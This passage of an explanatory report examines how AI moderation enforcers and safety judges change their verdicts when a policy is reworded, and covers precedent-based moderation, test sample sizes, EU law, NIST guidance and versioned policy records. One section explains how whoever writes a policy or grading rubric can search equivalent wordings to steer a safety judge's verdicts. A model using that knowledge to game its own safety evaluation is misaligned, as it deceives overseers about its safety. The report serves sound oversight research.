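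These figures come from calculations, not from a trial. Using five wordings would take about five times as much computing, and after each policy change someone would have to edit all five and check that they still meant the same thing.

A panel of different models might do better. The safety judges that Weng and colleagues tested mostly changed their verdicts on different records, so the other judges would often outvote one that changed. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results on appeals cases suggest that different models can share errors, so a panel could keep making the same mistake even if rewording rarely changed its decisions.

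### Deciding from precedents

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, avoid giving the enforcer a written policy at all. Their system, CaseLaw, comes from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote, and compares each new post with posts that moderators have already labelled. It works in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts the post's riskiest phrases and summarises its main claim, topic and style.
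2. A second model converts this summary into a list of numbers, so that similar posts have similar lists.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human moderator.

Moderators change the policy by changing the labels in the library. The researchers tested this on posts about conflict between men and women, which they sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions, such as those for posts that only explain the law or describe the pain of missing someone. These exemptions changed the correct label for 20% of the posts.

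CaseLaw's average precision (the share of its labels that were right) fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% after the policy change. Class-RAG, which gives a language model both the policy and similar past cases, fell from 79.5% to 66.0%. CaseLaw's result depended on relabelling many of its 40,000 library cases, about 8,000 if the changes were spread evenly. Moderators look for affected cases with keyword and similarity searches, and the old labels of any cases they miss will still count toward new decisions.

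Rewording the policy has no direct effect on CaseLaw's verdicts, because the policy isn't part of the system's input. The wording can still affect how moderators label the cases, as it did when platforms trained classifiers on human labels. The verdicts depend instead on which cases are in the library. F1 was 83.8% with 40,000 cases spread evenly across the labels, but 64.0% with 1,000. With 40,000 cases, it fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates.

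Near-duplicate cases in the library cause the same problem as errors shared by members of a panel. If nine of the 16 most similar cases are copies of one wrongly labelled post, that mistake can decide the verdict. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend adding cases that differ from those already in the library.

When the system processed the same posts five times, the five most similar cases for each post never changed. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the summaries instead of NoteCap, those cases changed for 8–12% of posts. A test closer to rewording a policy would be to have two teams of moderators build separate libraries from the same rules and then count how many posts received different verdicts, but Lu and colleagues did not run one.

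## How much stability oversight would need

No remedy that developers have tried makes an enforcer perfectly stable. Anyone who wants to rely on an enforcer therefore has to decide how much instability is acceptable and what evidence would show that the enforcer stays within that limit.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Weng and colleagues call invariance a "minimum bar" that a safety judge should clear before anyone treats its verdicts as ground truth. A judge passes if its excess flip rate stays below a chosen limit under every equivalent rewording. They don't require perfection, which would be a strange standard when human moderators are inconsistent too.

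Flips on clear cases support this view, because an enforcer that gives different verdicts under two equivalent policies must be wrong under one of them. If 4% of verdicts on clear cases flip between two wordings, the enforcer's average error rate across the two is at least 2%.

The opposing view is that an enforcer only needs to be accurate under the policy as worded. If it is right 99% of the time under the one text a platform uses, users have little reason to care how it would decide under a text nobody adopted. Mizrahi and colleagues, who want researchers to test models on many wordings, accept part of this argument. They say a developer building for one specific task may prefer to compare models by how well each does with its best instruction.

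This seems right for a platform with a fixed policy and reliable labels. If the policy is later reworded without changing its meaning, the platform can use the same labels to test the enforcer again. But if the platform tests several wordings and picks the best, the winner's score will tend to overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten wordings are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, and the platform compares them on 200 labelled posts. The winner will score about 93% on average by luck alone, so the platform needs to test it on new posts to measure its accuracy.

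The argument is weaker for AI judges in safety benchmarks, because their verdicts replace labels. A report that an agent acted unsafely in 12% of tasks would mislead readers if an equivalent rewording of the policy gave 16%.

The argument also fails if a platform publishes one version of its rules and gives its enforcer another. Users can follow only the published version, so both need to lead to the same verdicts.

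### When a stable verdict hides a choice

Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about enforcers that are too consistent. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen library books under a law against depictions of "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case because some passages allude to sex, but a "yes" or "no" from the model doesn't show that.

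Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, in which a panel of AI judges applied principles from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its models. The judges disagreed about what counted as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues proposed making the rules more precise or restricting how models may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people disagree about such questions, so the judges' disagreement shows that someone has to make a moral choice. They would be more worried if every judge had agreed, because the principle would seem to have only one correct reading.

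Still, a platform has to either keep a post or remove it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often need to pick one interpretation to be useful. The platform can choose the interpretation itself and write it into the policy. If it defines "harmful" as physically harmful, for example, the enforcer no longer has to choose between physical and emotional harm. The definition won't settle every borderline case, but if the enforcer's decision on a clear case still flips when the policy is reworded, the enforcer has failed to apply the definition. Instability is therefore most useful while people are still drafting the policy.

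### Whether flips identify ambiguous cases

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest sending cases where the decision flips between paraphrases of the policy to the people who write it, much as binocular labelling does. This would work best if flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases, but in Weng and colleagues' experiment they mostly weren't.

About 10% of ASSEBench records are ambiguous. Claude Haiku's excess flip rate was 3.3 points on clear records and 4.0 on ambiguous ones. In 1,000 typical records, a rewording would cause about 30 extra flips on clear records and 4 on ambiguous ones. About one in eight of these extra flips would involve an ambiguous record, barely better than the one in ten expected from choosing records at random. About 96 of the 100 ambiguous records would have no extra flip. The results for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek are similar.

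Sending people the cases whose verdicts change with the wording is still worthwhile, because it would catch errors on clear cases. But an enforcer that gives the same verdict under every wording may be consistently applying one contested reading. To find ambiguous cases, a platform also needs to have several people judge a sample independently and check where they disagree.

### What an enforcer should have to show

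An enforcer can do well on one aspect of stability and badly on another, so an overseer should set a separate requirement for each.

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Stability on clear cases | Reword the policy without changing its meaning and count the flips beyond rerun noise |
| Correct response to a changed rule | Make the policy stricter or more lenient and check cases whose right verdict is known under both versions |
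| Referral of unstable cases | Count how many of the cases that flip reach a person |
| Worst-case stability | Search for the equivalent wording that changes the most verdicts |

To meet the second requirement, an enforcer should change its verdict on the cases that an amendment covers and leave its other verdicts alone. Moving verdicts in the right direction, as Weng and colleagues' judges did, is not enough.

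Choosing which cases to refer is difficult. Some systems let a judge abstain when its confidence is low, but Weng and colleagues point out that a confident judge can still flip when someone rewords the policy. They suggest setting the confidence threshold for abstaining by checking which cases actually flip.

The number of referrals could also be large. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions a day, runs its enforcer under two wordings and refers every disagreement to moderators. If 5% of verdicts differ, moderators receive 50,000 cases a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes about 417 hours, or 52 eight-hour shifts. A platform that can't staff this could refer only the cases where an error would do the most harm.

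### How many decisions depend on phrasing

With an excess flip rate of 2%, about 20,000 of the platform's million daily decisions would depend on the policy's wording, or about 7.3 million a year.

As the Bluesky study showed, even a low flip rate can matter a lot where violations are rare. If the platform normally removes 30,000 posts a day and all 20,000 flips are from "keep" to "remove", removals rise by two-thirds. A platform where violations are rare should therefore limit flips both as a share of all decisions and as a share of removals.

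The limit should also depend on what happens after the verdict. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. It notes that aircraft systems must meet specific reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. By the same reasoning, an enforcer that bans accounts without human review should meet a much stricter limit than one that queues posts for moderators.

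### How many cases a test needs

Weng and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases, *n*, that a test needs to detect an excess flip rate of δ when rerun noise is *p*:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √((*p* + δ)(1 − *p* − δ))) ÷ δ]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rerun noise of 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

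| Excess flip rate to detect | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 185 |
| 3 points | 477 |
| 2 points | about 1,030 |
| 1 point | about 3,930 |

The paper gives the first two figures, and the other two come from the same formula. Halving δ roughly quadruples *n*, so small effects require far more cases.

Weng and colleagues' results suggest that the formula can require too few records for noisy judges, although they describe it as conservative. DeepSeek judged 200 records, slightly more than the 185 the formula required, but for three of the five rewrites its 95% confidence interval extended 5 to 6 points on either side of the estimate. With a margin of error of 5 points, a test would detect a true excess of 5 points only about half the time. One likely reason for the wide intervals is that the formula treats rerun noise as a known number, while the researchers had to estimate it from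 three runs per record.

A test that finds no significant effect doesn't prove that an enforcer is stable, since even a well-designed test will miss a fifth of effects of the size it was built to detect. An overseer should ask for an upper limit on the flip rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an enforcer doesn't flip on any of 3,000 clear cases, we can be 95% confident that its flip rate is below about 0.1%. With 185 cases and no flips, the limit would be 1.6%.

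Even a flip rate of 0.1% could mean 1,000 flips in a million clear decisions. To meet the standard, an enforcer must also very rarely change its decision when rerun with the same wording. If it did so on 5% of clear cases, about 150 of the 3,000 would flip even if rewording had no effect. The cases also have to be independent, because 3,000 near-copies of the same few posts would be much weaker evidence.

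The limit applies only to the rewordings in the test. Suppose a tester draws 20 equivalent rewordings at random and the enforcer passes under all of them. At 95% confidence, it could still fail under as many as 14% of the rewordings the tester might have drawn.

### When the policy's author wants a particular outcome

Weng and colleagues tested the ordinary variation in wording that arises when different teams write the same policy. They did not search for the most damaging wording, so their flip rates are weak evidence of what someone could achieve by choosing the wording deliberately.

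Suppose each equivalent rewording has a 4% chance of changing the verdict on a particular case. If these chances are independent, a policy author who tries 20 rewordings has a 56% chance of finding at least one that changes the verdict. In practice, the author will have the most influence over borderline cases, which are often the ones in dispute.

An AI company that writes the rubric for grading its own model has an incentive to try many wordings and publish the one that gives the best safety score. Every sentence of the published rubric would still be a fair statement of the policy. The same problem arises when a lawyer or a government official writes the question that a model will answer.

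Worst-case stability matters most in these situations. A tester could measure it by searching for the equivalent wording that changes the most verdicts, as Sclar and colleagues searched for the best and worst prompt layouts. It may be easier to prevent the interested party from choosing the wording. An outside body could fix the wording before anyone sees results, or draw it at random from a set that reviewers have certified as equivalent.

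### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets reliability requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the main provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies".

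The article does not mention rewording. A regulator could reasonably treat flips between equivalent policies as inconsistencies. But the article requires consistent levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change. A company with a high flip rate could therefore argue that it had met that requirement.

Many enforcers also fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes grading students and helping judges apply the law to facts, but not ordinary moderation of social media posts.

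The high-risk rules don't apply yet because EU legislators postponed them through an amending law, which ministers adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new dates in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

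The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Under the law, a company that follows these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so the standards could settle whether robustness includes stability under rewording. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which could include flip rates.

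The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers moderation directly. Article 14 requires online services to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. Under Article 17, a service that removes a user's post generally must explain which rule the post broke and why, and say whether it used automated tools. Users of most larger platforms can complain under Article 20, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Platforms' transparency reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

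None of these provisions requires a platform to test equivalent wordings. An arbitrary difference in treatment might breach the duty to be objective, but a user would struggle to discover it, because an enforcer can generate a plausible reason for either verdict and the user sees only one. When an agent in Weng and colleagues' data republished public-health material, DeepSeek's output described this as a harmless retrieval of public information under one equivalent wording of the policy. Under another, which only replaced words with synonyms, the output labelled the same conduct unsafe and cited the source's copyright notice.

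### Evaluation standards

Guidance for people who test AI systems comes closer to addressing rewording. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives 31 March 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft.

The researchers from Princeton University commented that the draft discusses sensitivity to prompts but understates the problem. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often coped well with technical failures, such as a tool timing out, but could fail when someone reworded the same request. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily but their overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability measure combines several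 properties, so it doesn't show how much sensitivity to wording changed. The researchers asked NIST to recommend equivalent rephrasings, repeated runs and reports of worst-case results. They tested reworded requests to agents, so NIST would also need to mention policies and rubrics for the advice to cover AI judges.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to use the same rubric and grader for every model they compare, check the grader for bias, and compare its scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU.

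Using one rubric prevents differences in wording from favouring one model by accident, but every result then depends on that rubric's wording. When Weng and colleagues rewrote their policy, between 2.9% and 7.4% of records switched between pass and fail, depending on the judge. If two models' safety scores differ by only a point or two, a different rubric might reverse their order. Evaluators could repeat the comparison under a few equivalent rubrics and report whether the ranking holds.

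### Records of policy versions

An overseer investigating a disputed verdict needs to know which text the enforcer received. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a policy prompt's structure, formatting and phrasing, with the reason for each. It would work like version control for code. Logs could also record what the enforcer received, which parts of the policy the prompt referred to and what the enforcer decided.

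Such a record can help show whether a change in verdicts followed an edit. This matters because policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's supplier can all affect the outcome, and each could blame the others. The record can't, however, explain how the model reached a verdict.

Palla and colleagues say it is hard to decide which edits to document. Documenting every changed comma would take too much time, but an edit that leaves the meaning unchanged can still shift the enforcer's behaviour. Software can help by saving every version automatically. The platform could then run each new version on a fixed set of cases, and ask for a written explanation and a human review only when the new wording changes more decisions than rerunning the old wording does.

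In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators who refine a prompt or rubric between runs to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. This would also make it easier to notice an evaluator who had tried 20 wordings and reported only one.

To reproduce a verdict, an overseer needs the policy text and a record of the model version, the temperature and the rule for reading the model's output. Weng and colleagues include most of these settings on their Judge Card. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, an overseer can't rerun the old policy on it even with a complete record, so a platform that expects disputes should test equivalent wordings while the model is still available and keep the results.
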